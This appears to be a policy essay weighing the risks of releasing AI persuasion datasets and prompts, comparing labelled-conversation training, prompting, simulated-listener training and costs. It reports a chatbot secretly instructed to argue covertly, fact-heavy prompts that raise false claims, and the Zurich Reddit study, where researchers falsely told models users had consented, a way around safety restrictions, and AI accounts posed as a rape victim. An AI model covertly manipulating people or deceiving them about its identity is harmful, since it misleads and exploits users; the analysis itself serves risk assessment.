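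Suppose half the texts in a dataset cite statistics, and doing so makes a text 1 point more persuasive. With N readings, the standard error of the estimated advantage is about 30/√N points. For Anthropic's roughly 3,900 ratings, that is 0.48 points, so the advantage is about twice the standard error and is barely distinguishable from chance. For AISI's 56,283 conversations, the standard error is 0.13 points, so the advantage is nearly eight times the standard error.

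The difference between the two datasets is clearer for smaller effects. In AISI's study, each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Noise would hide an effect that small in Anthropic's dataset, but it would probably be detectable in AISI's. Anthropic's ratings are also coarse, since one step on their 1 to 7 scale is equivalent to about 17 points out of 100. Finke tried to predict persuasiveness from the same ratings and got mixed results, as one would expect if the ratings contain little usable signal.

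AISI also used its labels differently, to train a reward model that only chose among drafts, whereas Dalmiere and colleagues used the ratings to adjust the writing model. They drew their pairs from arguments that the model had already learned to imitate, and suggest that this left it little more to learn from them. Neither team tried the other's method on its own data, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the number of labels.

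The disagreement over imitation needs another explanation, because AISI's imitation did use outcome labels, as a filter, and still added only 0.26 points. To choose examples for imitation, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* first dropped conversations with the least persuasive models. It then predicted each remaining participant's final opinion from their initial opinion, their background and the issue, and kept the quarter of conversations in which the final opinion exceeded the prediction by the most.

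Noise explains why the filter accomplished so little. The top quarter of a bell curve is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. With one participant per conversation, the correlation between the recorded change and the true effect is about 0.13. If true effects vary by 2 points, the selected conversations would be better than average by

1.27 × 0.13 × 2 = 0.33 points

That is close to the 0.26 points AISI measured. The calculation ignores the removal of the weakest models, but it suggests that the fine-tuned models were trained on conversations barely more persuasive than the rest.

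AISI's results don't fit well with the idea that imitation works when the examples come from a better writer, as it did for the small Llama model with Claude's arguments. About three-quarters of the conversations that passed AISI's first filter were with GPT-4o, which was a better persuader than either Llama model. The Llama models' gain in accuracy suggests that they learned something from GPT-4o, but not how to persuade.

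The format may matter because a 250-word argument is complete in itself, so a model can copy its structure and use it on another topic. A good reply in a conversation answers what someone has just said, so it may not work as well on another person. Participants also sent the small model fewer messages once it had been trained by imitation, 4.4 on average instead of 5.4, which could have cancelled out some improvement in the replies. But the reward model also shortened conversations with the small model, to 4.8 messages, and still made it more persuasive.

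The starting model seems the most likely reason for the difference. AISI's Llama models could already argue competently, while Dalmiere and colleagues began with a Llama model trained on conspiracy websites, so good examples had far more to correct. A simple experiment would separate these explanations by training the ordinary chat version of the same Llama model on Anthropic's arguments and comparing it, under identical instructions, with a copy that hadn't received that training.

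The evidence so far doesn't show that either the text or the labels are the only dangerous part of a dataset. Publishing text without labels is probably still safer, but the result from Anthropic's data weakens the claim that imitating the text adds nothing. How much the text adds depends on whether it is better than what a persuader's model already writes. Claude models from 2024 or earlier wrote most of Anthropic's arguments. Today's open models are much more capable, so they would probably gain little from training on those arguments.

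Labels may stay useful longer because they record how people respond, but their value depends heavily on how many there are. With 500 labelled conversations, the standard error in the statistics example would be about 1.3 points, which is larger than the effect. A team could therefore publish 500 labelled conversations for fact-checking without giving a persuader much to train on.

Small releases can add up, however, even if each team correctly judges that its own dataset is too small to matter. If eleven teams each published 5,000 labelled conversations, the total would be about as many as AISI used to train its reward model. Differences in topics and rating scales would make the datasets harder to combine, but a developer could convert each study's scores into rankings and train on those.

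## Whether persuaders need the released data

The harm from publishing a persuasion dataset depends partly on what researchers call uplift, the ability that persuaders gain from the release beyond what they would have without it. If a campaign can get an equally persuasive model by writing a good prompt or paying for its own experiment, the release gives it little uplift. The alternatives vary in who can use them and in whether anyone has shown that they work on people.

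### Capable models with only a prompt

The easiest alternative is to tell a commercial model to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested six such models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with instructions but no further training. The table shows how many percentage points each group of human persuaders moved British participants on policy issues, compared with a neutral chat, and how many more the AI moved them.

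| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations. In the first two of the four experiments, the best of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. The AI persuaded 48% of the people who had initially opposed its position, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

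The canvassers in the donation experiment knew the cause well, since their firm had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

Prompted models also do better than ordinary campaign material. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first experiment, four chatbots argued that immigrants in the country illegally should qualify for lower in-state college fees. They raised support by an average of 20 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbots had an advantage, since a seven-turn conversation takes longer than a short video. They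 never refused to do the persuading, so a political campaign would not have needed to get around any refusals.

These results show that a persuader with access to these models can outperform professionals without doing any training. The models themselves may still have learned from persuasion data, possibly including public collections such as ChangeMyView, but their developers don't publish everything they train on.

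A covert operation may want to avoid commercial services, which can close its account, so the better comparison for it is an open model with a prompt. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested one in a side experiment on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. A single conversation with DeepSeek V3.2, which anyone can download, moved people 0.56 standard deviations towards the view they had opposed. Claude Sonnet 5 moved people 0.82, though the difference could be due to chance. DeepSeek V3.2 is far too big for a laptop, but an operation could run it on rented servers.

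Open models also improve without help from persuasion researchers. In the *Nature* commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) summarize AISI's 2025 finding that persuasiveness rose by about 1.6 points with every tenfold increase in a model's computing power. At that rate, matching the 2.32 points that the reward model added to AISI's Llama models would take about 28 times as much computing power (10^(2.32/1.6) ≈ 28). A persuader could get a similar gain by downloading a much larger model.

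That persuader could also use the labelled conversations. The uplift would then be whatever the data added to the better model, which averaged well under one point for the commercial models in AISI's experiments.

### Training against simulated listeners

A developer can train a persuader with a language model in place of human participants. The persuading model writes a message, and a second model, playing the listener, rates its agreement with a claim before and after reading the message. The increase in agreement is the reward, and training makes messages that earn high rewards more likely. This is reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error instead of copying examples. This setup needs no human ratings, and the developer can use the simulated listener to score thousands of messages, paying only for computing.

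Cheng and You used this method to train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, using claims from four public collections, including Anthropic's dataset and ChangeMyView, as topics to argue about. Three rounds of messages moved the simulated listener by an average of 0.21 points on a scale from 1 to 7 before training, and by 0.38 after. But DeepSeek-R1, a much larger open model, moved the same listener by 1.27 points without this training. Cheng and You recruited 45 people to judge whether the listener's reactions in 149 transcripts were reasonable, but the trained model didn't try to persuade them.

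*ToMAP* adds two steps to the same basic method. The persuader first lists objections the listener might have, and a separate program estimates how strongly the listener holds each one. The table gives the average change in agreement, on a scale of 0 to 100, for three listeners. Both trained persuaders have 3 billion parameters, and their training used only the Qwen listener.

| Persuader | Qwen listener | Llama listener | Phi-4 listener | Average |
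|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 3.3 | 24.2 | 12.5 |
| Small Qwen model, untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 | 11.8 |
| Small Qwen model with ToMAP | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 | 17.5 |
| Small Llama model, untrained | 10.1 | 7.9 | 19.2 | 12.4 |
| Small Llama model with ToMAP | 23.8 | 18.9 | 30.4 | 24.4 |

Both trained models beat GPT-4o on average, but the Qwen model's success depended heavily on the listener. Training more than doubled its effect on the listener it had practised with but hardly changed its effect on Phi-4, which GPT-4o persuaded more than the Qwen model did. Reinforcement learning without the two aids lowered the Qwen model's persuasion score with Phi-4 to 16.2. The Llama model improved with all three listeners, so at least some of what it learned worked on more than one listener.

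The paper defends using simulated listeners partly by arguing that models and people largely agree about what is persuasive. But the models Anthropic tested in 2024 were poor judges of what persuades people, and simulated listeners can be very easy to convince. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested persuaders on invented everyday scenarios, such as getting someone to take up vertical farming. When neither side knew the exact odds and payoffs, a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and a simple prompt got simulated listeners to accept its proposal 74% of the time, a rate few human salespeople reach.

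A large model can also supply training examples for smaller ones. He and colleagues collected about 1,700 successful dialogues for each setting from DeepSeek-V3.1 and trained smaller models to imitate them. In one version of the task, the persuader received the probabilities and payoffs behind each scenario and presented its reasoning as a calculation. Imitation raised the smallest model's success rate in that version from 51% to 95%. When the model had to work out the numbers itself, the rate rose only from 76% to 78%. The model may mainly have learned to present figures it was given.

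Developers can also try to make the simulated listeners more like people. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave listeners different rules for updating their beliefs. For example, if the evidence should raise someone's belief that a defendant is guilty from 50% to 80%, a cautious listener might move only halfway, to 65%. The researchers trained small persuader models on cases from London's Old Bailey court. Persuaders that practised against a variety of listeners changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than those that practised only against perfectly logical ones. The advantage held when the listener was GPT-5-mini, which is also a language model, not a person.

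These gains were all measured on model audiences, so simulated listeners are an unproven substitute for human outcome labels. But withholding human data would do little to prevent training with simulated listeners, because that training used the public datasets mostly for topics to argue about, and anyone can come up with those.

### Likes, clicks and campaign records

Companies also leave a public record of which messages worked. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Singh, Singla and colleagues, 2025) used tweets from business accounts to build PersuasionArena's 1.57 million tweet pairs, and trained an open 13-billion-parameter model on them. The model picked the more popular tweet in a pair about 79% of the time, compared with 57% for GPT-4o.

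The trained model also beat GPT-4o at rewriting unpopular tweets, but the judge was another model trained on the same collection, including the tweets in the test. Such a judge gives higher scores to whatever tends to earn likes, so a model trained on likes has an advantage. Singh and colleagues report that the model's skills carried over to other tasks, including predicting how readers had reacted to Anthropic's arguments. Predicting reactions helps in choosing between drafts, but it doesn't show that the model's own writing changes opinions.

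Meta has trained a model on private data and tested it on a real audience. The model in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* learned from about 7 million pairs of advertisements that differed only in their main text. In a ten-week trial with nearly 35,000 advertisers, some received suggestions from this model and others from a version trained only to imitate good advertisements. The first group's click rate was 6.7% higher, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The model had only 7 billion parameters, so the result supports the worry that good outcome data can make a small model more effective.

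Clicks, however, are a poor measure of persuasion. Meta's researchers would have preferred to train on purchases, but those were too rare to give a clear signal. Clicks are probably an even worse measure in politics, because people may click on a party's advertisement out of annoyance. Meta also owns the data, so they don't help a group that has no data of its own.

A large political campaign may be able to collect better data through its ordinary work than it would get from a released dataset. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, and that some platforms let volunteers hold two-way conversations with voters. If a campaign sends two versions of an appeal to randomly chosen halves of its list and records who donates, it has data on the real behaviour of the people it wants to persuade. Published conversations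 in which British survey participants discuss national policy would probably be less useful to it. A new campaign with no list would not have this kind of data.

### What the conversations would cost to buy

Anyone with enough money could repeat AISI's data collection. Its reward model learned from 56,283 conversations, and conversations in the 2025 study lasted nine minutes on average. At £12 an hour, the participants' pay would be

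56,283 × (9/60) × £12 = £101,309

or about £101,000. This is an illustration, not AISI's actual bill, because the hourly rate comes from the 2026 study. It also leaves out the time people spend on survey questions, the recruitment platform's fees and the cost of running the model. If the questions took six minutes and the fees added a third, the total would be about £225,000.

A government, a large company or a well-funded national campaign could afford either price, but most local campaigns, small charities and lone extremists could afford neither. Publication would save those who can afford the experiment some money and a few months of work, while the rest would gain the full improvement that the data could make to their models.

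A tenth of the conversations would cost about £10,000, but the estimates would be less precise. In the earlier example, where citing statistics made a text one point more persuasive, the standard error would rise from 0.13 to 0.4 points. The developer could probably still detect a one-point advantage but would miss many smaller ones.

Testing a finished persuader is cheaper than collecting data to train it. A developer who had trained a model with simulated listeners could check the result by having 1,000 people talk to it and another 1,000 talk to the original. Paying them at the same rates would cost £3,600, and the comparison would be accurate to within about 1.4 points. That is precise enough to detect a gain as large as the one AISI's Llama models got from the reward model.

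Besides the cost, a covert operation that wanted to collect its own data would have to recruit thousands of participants through a company that knows who is paying and may ask what the study is for. It could use a front company posing as a market research firm, but every extra step makes discovery more likely, a risk it could avoid by downloading a public dataset.

### Whether skill is what holds persuaders back

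A more persuasive model is of limited use if its effects soon fade. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* rated the same policy issues again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

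If training made the AI a third more persuasive, as it did AISI's Llama models, and the extra effect faded at the same rate, the AI would gain 4.3 points on the day, but only about 0.6 would remain at the follow-up. With the 6% gain that AISI found for commercial models, the figures would be 0.8 and 0.1 points. A campaign would probably do better to hold its conversations shortly before the vote.

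Persuaders also have to get people's attention. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, and counts both when comparing the costs of chatbots and ordinary campaigning. In most experiments, researchers guarantee that people receive the message by paying them to have the conversation.

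Velez and colleagues tested AI persuasion in a setting where a persuasive conversation wasn't guaranteed. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for everyday tasks for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the topic.

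The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. On a question about a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points in the share of people taking the side the chatbot argued for. The 1-point estimate is uncertain, ranging from a 1.6-point loss to a 3.7-point gain.

Much of the difficulty was finding a chance to raise the subject. The researchers had chosen one related to jobs and money and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, the chatbot had raised it with only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The team then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to the home page, but 40% of the group never encountered the subject.

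Limited reach explains only part of the weak result. The covert instructions increased the share of people who received at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Among those people, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, and

0.51 × 0.068 = 0.035

which matches the overall result apart from rounding. Even if everyone had received an argument, the effect would have been less than a fifth of that of the open conversation.

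Timing may account for some of the remaining gap, since people answered the final questions immediately after the open conversation but often weeks after a covert argument. Among people whose conversations offered an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect of receiving an argument was 0.14. The covert arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. How persuasive a brief remark is depends partly on skill, so better training might help. Velez and colleagues used only instructions and acknowledge that persuasion training could produce larger effects.

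A bolder chatbot might also drive people away. Even with the restrained version, participants were slightly more likely to think it was biased and trying to persuade them. They were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

This experiment is most relevant to a company that secretly changes its own chatbot. An outside influence operation can argue openly and at length, but it has to get strangers to reply. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* points out that messaging services use identity checks that can keep such operations out. Waiting for voters to bring up politics themselves wouldn't reach many of them either. According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, though the midterms were weeks away.

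### Who could turn a small gain into harm

Supporters of withholding can reply that small effects matter when an audience is large. Velez and colleagues agree that an effect the size of theirs could matter in a close election. If ten million voters used a chatbot that raised support for a policy by one percentage point, the policy would gain 100,000 supporters. But a company with ten million users can collect its own labels by asking users their opinions or observing what they do next, so it has little need for released data.

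Another reply is that weaker groups have the most to gain from the data, because they may be limited to small models and can't afford to run an experiment. But many of them also lack an audience. If a local extremist group can get only 200 people to talk to its chatbot, making each conversation a third more effective won't change many more minds, although a single recruit to violence could do serious harm.

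The greatest risk is therefore from groups that can reach many people but have neither good data nor a safe way to collect it. One example might be the operator of a large network of fake accounts, who can send millions of messages cheaply and, with AI, doesn't need to hire people to answer the replies. A published set of labelled conversations could help the operator make better use of those replies.

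Fraud is different because fading effects and limited reach offer little protection against it. A criminal needs only a few victims, and someone who regrets a bank transfer the next morning has already lost the money. In the donation experiment, a prompted model had a large immediate effect on how much people gave, though they could lose at most £1.

AISI's conversations are less clearly useful to a fraudster. Their labels record changes in political opinions, which may be a poor guide to what makes people hand over money. A new dataset of tens of thousands of conversations labelled by whether people paid would call for more caution than one of the same size labelled by their opinions about tax or housing.

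## Publishing the prompts that proved most persuasive

AISI withholds its conversations but publishes the prompts that produced them, which are the written instructions a model receives before a conversation. The supplement to *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* prints every prompt, and the supplement to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* does the same for the 2026 experiments. The best prompt raised persuasion by about as much as training did, so if labelled conversations are too risky to release because they could make a model more persuasive, the prompts need the same scrutiny.

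### Eight sets of instructions

In the 2025 comparison, every model had to win support for a given position without revealing this goal. The researchers then added one of eight further instructions at random. One was simply to be as persuasive as possible. Another described several techniques for the model to choose from. The other six each described one approach, such as telling stories or pointing out that many people already agree.

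The instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect 27% larger than the plain request's (10.60 points against 8.34). The next-best instruction beat the plain request by only 1.37 points. Two techniques did significantly worse than the plain request: moral reframing, which ties a position to values the person already holds, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the person's views and listens before arguing.

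Deep canvassing did keep people talking. In the first round of conversations, participants whose details weren't given to the model sent it an average of 7.9 messages under the deep canvassing prompt, compared with 6.8 under the facts prompt. But the model was instructed to hold back its evidence until it understood the person's view, and conversations ended after ten turns at most, so it may have started arguing too late. The researchers also point out that people may see AI as less empathetic than a human. The result therefore applies to AI persuaders and doesn't show that human canvassers should stop listening.

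The facts prompt also made models less accurate. Besides the drop from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of claims rated accurate fell from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

The number of false claims rose much more than these percentages suggest, because the prompt also produced more claims. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 per conversation with the facts prompt and fewer than 10 without it. At the measured error rates, that is

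25 × 0.38 = 9.5 and 10 × 0.22 = 2.2

or nine or ten false claims in a conversation instead of about two. AISI's reward model, by comparison, lowered the Llama models' accuracy by only about two percentage points. If the fact-checker is right, the published prompt did more damage to accuracy than training on the withheld conversations.

### Prompting compared with training

The table compares the gain from the facts prompt with the gains from the reward model. The prompt's gain is the study's direct estimate, which differs slightly from the gap between the two averages.

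| Change | Effect before | Gain | What the persuader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts prompt instead of a plain request, all models | 8.34 | 2.29 | A paragraph of text |
| Reward model, open Llama models | 7.3 | 2.32 | 56,283 labelled conversations |
| Reward model, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.63 | 56,283 labelled conversations |

On these figures, the paragraph AISI published is as useful as the withheld conversations to someone using a raw Llama model, and more than three times as useful to someone using a commercial model.

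The rows aren't strictly comparable, though. The prompt's gain is an average over nearly all the models in the study, from tiny open ones to GPT-4.5, while each reward-model figure covers only a few. The first row also uses a different baseline, a plain request, whereas the reward-model rows use an average over all eight instructions, including the facts prompt.

The average across many models probably understates how much the facts prompt would help a persuader who has access to the best ones. Its advantage was significantly larger with GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the most persuasive models in the study, than with the older GPT-4o.

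A persuader could also use both methods. The reward model chose among replies that the model had written under the same prompt, so its gain came on top of the prompt's. The two methods also seem to work partly differently. Each extra claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion, and the reward model added 1.15 claims to the Llama models' conversations. Those extra claims would explain 0.35 points of the reward model's 2.32-point gain, or about 15%. This estimate is rough because the 0.30 comes from comparing prompts rather than from the Llama models.

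The study's most persuasive combinations of model, prompt, personalization and training moved people by an estimated 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. The best model, when paired with the reward model, averaged 12.74 points across all eight prompts. If the top combinations used that pairing, as seems likely, the right prompt and some personalization added about three points to its average.

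If the gains from the prompts and the conversations add up, a persuader who has copied AISI's prompts can still benefit from its conversations. That would weaken the argument that AISI might as well release the conversations because the prompts are already public.

### What withholding a prompt would achieve

Researchers can't state a finding about a prompt precisely without including the prompt. "Use facts" is a fair summary of AISI's prompt, but the full text, about 135 words long, also has instructions to use analogies, correct misconceptions and avoid emotional appeals. Any of these might have contributed to the result.

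Repeating an experiment can require even more detail. In 2026, AISI tested whether AI would still beat elite debaters if it had to write messages of the same length. The models followed instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers set a new target each day:

new target = (goal − p × average so far) / (1 − p)

where p is the share of the conversations already collected. Suppose the goal is 51 words and the first half of the messages have averaged 60. The new target is (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5, or 42 words. Someone who simply asked for 51 words throughout could get longer or shorter messages, and message length was one of the things that the experiment was meant to control.

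Another argument for publication is that persuaders could easily guess the prompt. The abstract of the 2025 paper already reveals that models persuade by supplying information, and any good chatbot could turn that finding into a prompt.

This argument conflicts with the one about replication. The 2025 paper notes that small changes to a prompt can alter how a model behaves. If the exact wording matters, researchers need it, but publishing it also gives a persuader something better than a guess. If the wording doesn't matter, a persuader's guess works as well as the original, but researchers could also manage with a summary. Neither AISI study compared its prompt with a one-sentence version. About 2,000 conversations with each prompt would be enough to measure the difference to within roughly one point.

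Developers also need effective prompts to test whether their models refuse to follow them. Refusals seem to be rare, judging by Chen, Kalla and Le's experiment, so it might be more useful to test whether a model stays accurate when told to persuade with facts. AISI could share the prompts privately with large companies instead of publishing them, but many other people build or test open models, and AISI would struggle to identify them all.

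The main argument for withholding a prompt is that anyone can use it by pasting a paragraph into a chatbot, whereas a reward model requires data, computing and some expertise. The same strategy can also be used with new models as soon as they appear. AISI's 2026 comparison with human persuaders used it with several models released after the 2025 experiments. That comparison doesn't show how much of the AI's success was due to the prompt, because no group of models received only a plain request.

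The prompt seems to be of little use to people who want to persuade others themselves. AISI showed elite debaters how it had prompted the AI as part of their coaching, but the coaching didn't make them significantly more persuasive. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but that was only 1.6 extra claims.

Supervised access wouldn't protect a prompt either, because a limit on file sizes wouldn't stop 135 words from leaving a secure environment, and a reader could remember the gist. To keep the technique from persuaders, AISI would have had to keep the finding secret too. Regulators and the public then wouldn't know that chatbots persuade best when they supply a lot of facts, or that many of those facts may be wrong.

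### Whether the two policies are consistent

AISI withheld transcripts to protect privacy and to avoid making a model more persuasive. The first reason clearly doesn't apply to prompts, but the second does. If AISI judged releases only by how much more persuasive they could make a model, publishing the prompt while withholding the conversations would be inconsistent.

The decisions to publish the prompts and withhold the transcripts are easier to reconcile if the test is how much each would help with persuasion. A persuader who has read the abstract could probably write a similar prompt in a few minutes, but would have to pay thousands of people to produce similar conversations. Withholding the prompt would also do more damage to the research than withholding the transcripts, because the comparison of prompts is one of its main findings. The 2026 data statement explains why the transcripts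 are closed, but not why the prompts are open.

Under this test, a team should still withhold some prompts. Suppose a company tested thousands of wordings on real people and used software to combine the most effective ones. The final prompt might contain phrases nobody would have guessed, and its few hundred words would reflect the results of all those trials. Publishing it would therefore be more like publishing a reward model than publishing AISI's paragraph.

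The risk of publishing a prompt also depends on what the prompt is meant to change. In the public policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, adding manipulative instructions to the model's hidden goal made no significant difference to people's beliefs or actions. The instructions did more often strengthen existing preferences in the investment task and reverse them in the task about food supplements. A prompt that changes what people do with their money or health would be more useful to a fraudster than one that changes their opinion of a policy such as high-speed rail.

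Akbulut and colleagues summarize their instructions in a few sentences, so readers can learn what the experiment compared without getting prompts they could copy. This seems a reasonable compromise for manipulative prompts. It would protect very little in AISI's case, because even a summary would reveal most of the technique.

### The Zurich experiment

Critics of a 2025 experiment on Reddit's ChangeMyView objected to the deception and lack of consent rather than the danger of releasing prompts or data. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a draft summary by researchers at the University of Zurich, describes how accounts replied to 1,061 posts over four months without disclosing that AI had written the replies. Models wrote 16 drafts for each post, another model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked it for harmful content. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment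 using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts' false identities included a rape victim and a trauma counsellor.

The experiment also roughly compares prompting with training on public persuasion data. The researchers randomly assigned each post one of three types of reply.

| Source of the replies | Share that won a delta |
|---|---|
| Ordinary models, shown only the post | 17% |
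| Ordinary models, also given guesses about the poster's age, politics and other traits | 18% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on earlier comments that had won deltas | 9% |
| Human commenters | 3% |

The ordinary models did about twice as well as the one trained to imitate successful comments. This fits AISI's finding that imitation added almost nothing, but it is weak evidence because the groups' margins of error overlap and the groups differed in more than their training, since the ordinary replies came from a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1.

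The comparison with people is even less certain. The researchers dropped posts that their authors later deleted, which left only 478. If people who had not changed their minds were more likely to delete their posts, the AI's success rates are too high. *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, an article in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, also criticizes the lack of controls for deleted posts, bots and trolls.

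The draft explains each stage of the process but prints no prompts. Pursuit, however, quotes a line in which the researchers falsely told the models that the participants had given informed consent. This suggests another reason to publish prompts, since they let outsiders see how researchers behaved. A summary saying only that the researchers told the models to write persuasive replies would have left out the false statement. But Pursuit describes the line as a way to bypass safety restrictions, so printing it could also help others bypass them. A team in this position could disclose that it had misled the model and leave out the wording.

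The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only afterwards, and gave them a list of the accounts they had used. The moderators included the list in a public post, which the AI Incident Database reproduces. Readers could use the list to find the AI's comments and see which had won deltas, so it served as an informal release of labelled data until Reddit removed the accounts and their comments a short time later.

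The moderators asked the university to block publication. The university replied that it had no power to do so, and that suppressing the work would be disproportionate because the findings were important and the risks minimal. It did give the lead researcher a formal warning. Reddit's chief legal officer said the company planned to make formal legal demands. The university later told 404 Media that the researchers had decided not to publish (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they also permanently stopped using the dataset.

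By then the draft was already circulating. When its public link stopped working, Retraction Watch replaced the link with a copy it had downloaded. So anyone can still read that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people on ChangeMyView, but without the data they can't check whether the deleted posts distorted that result.
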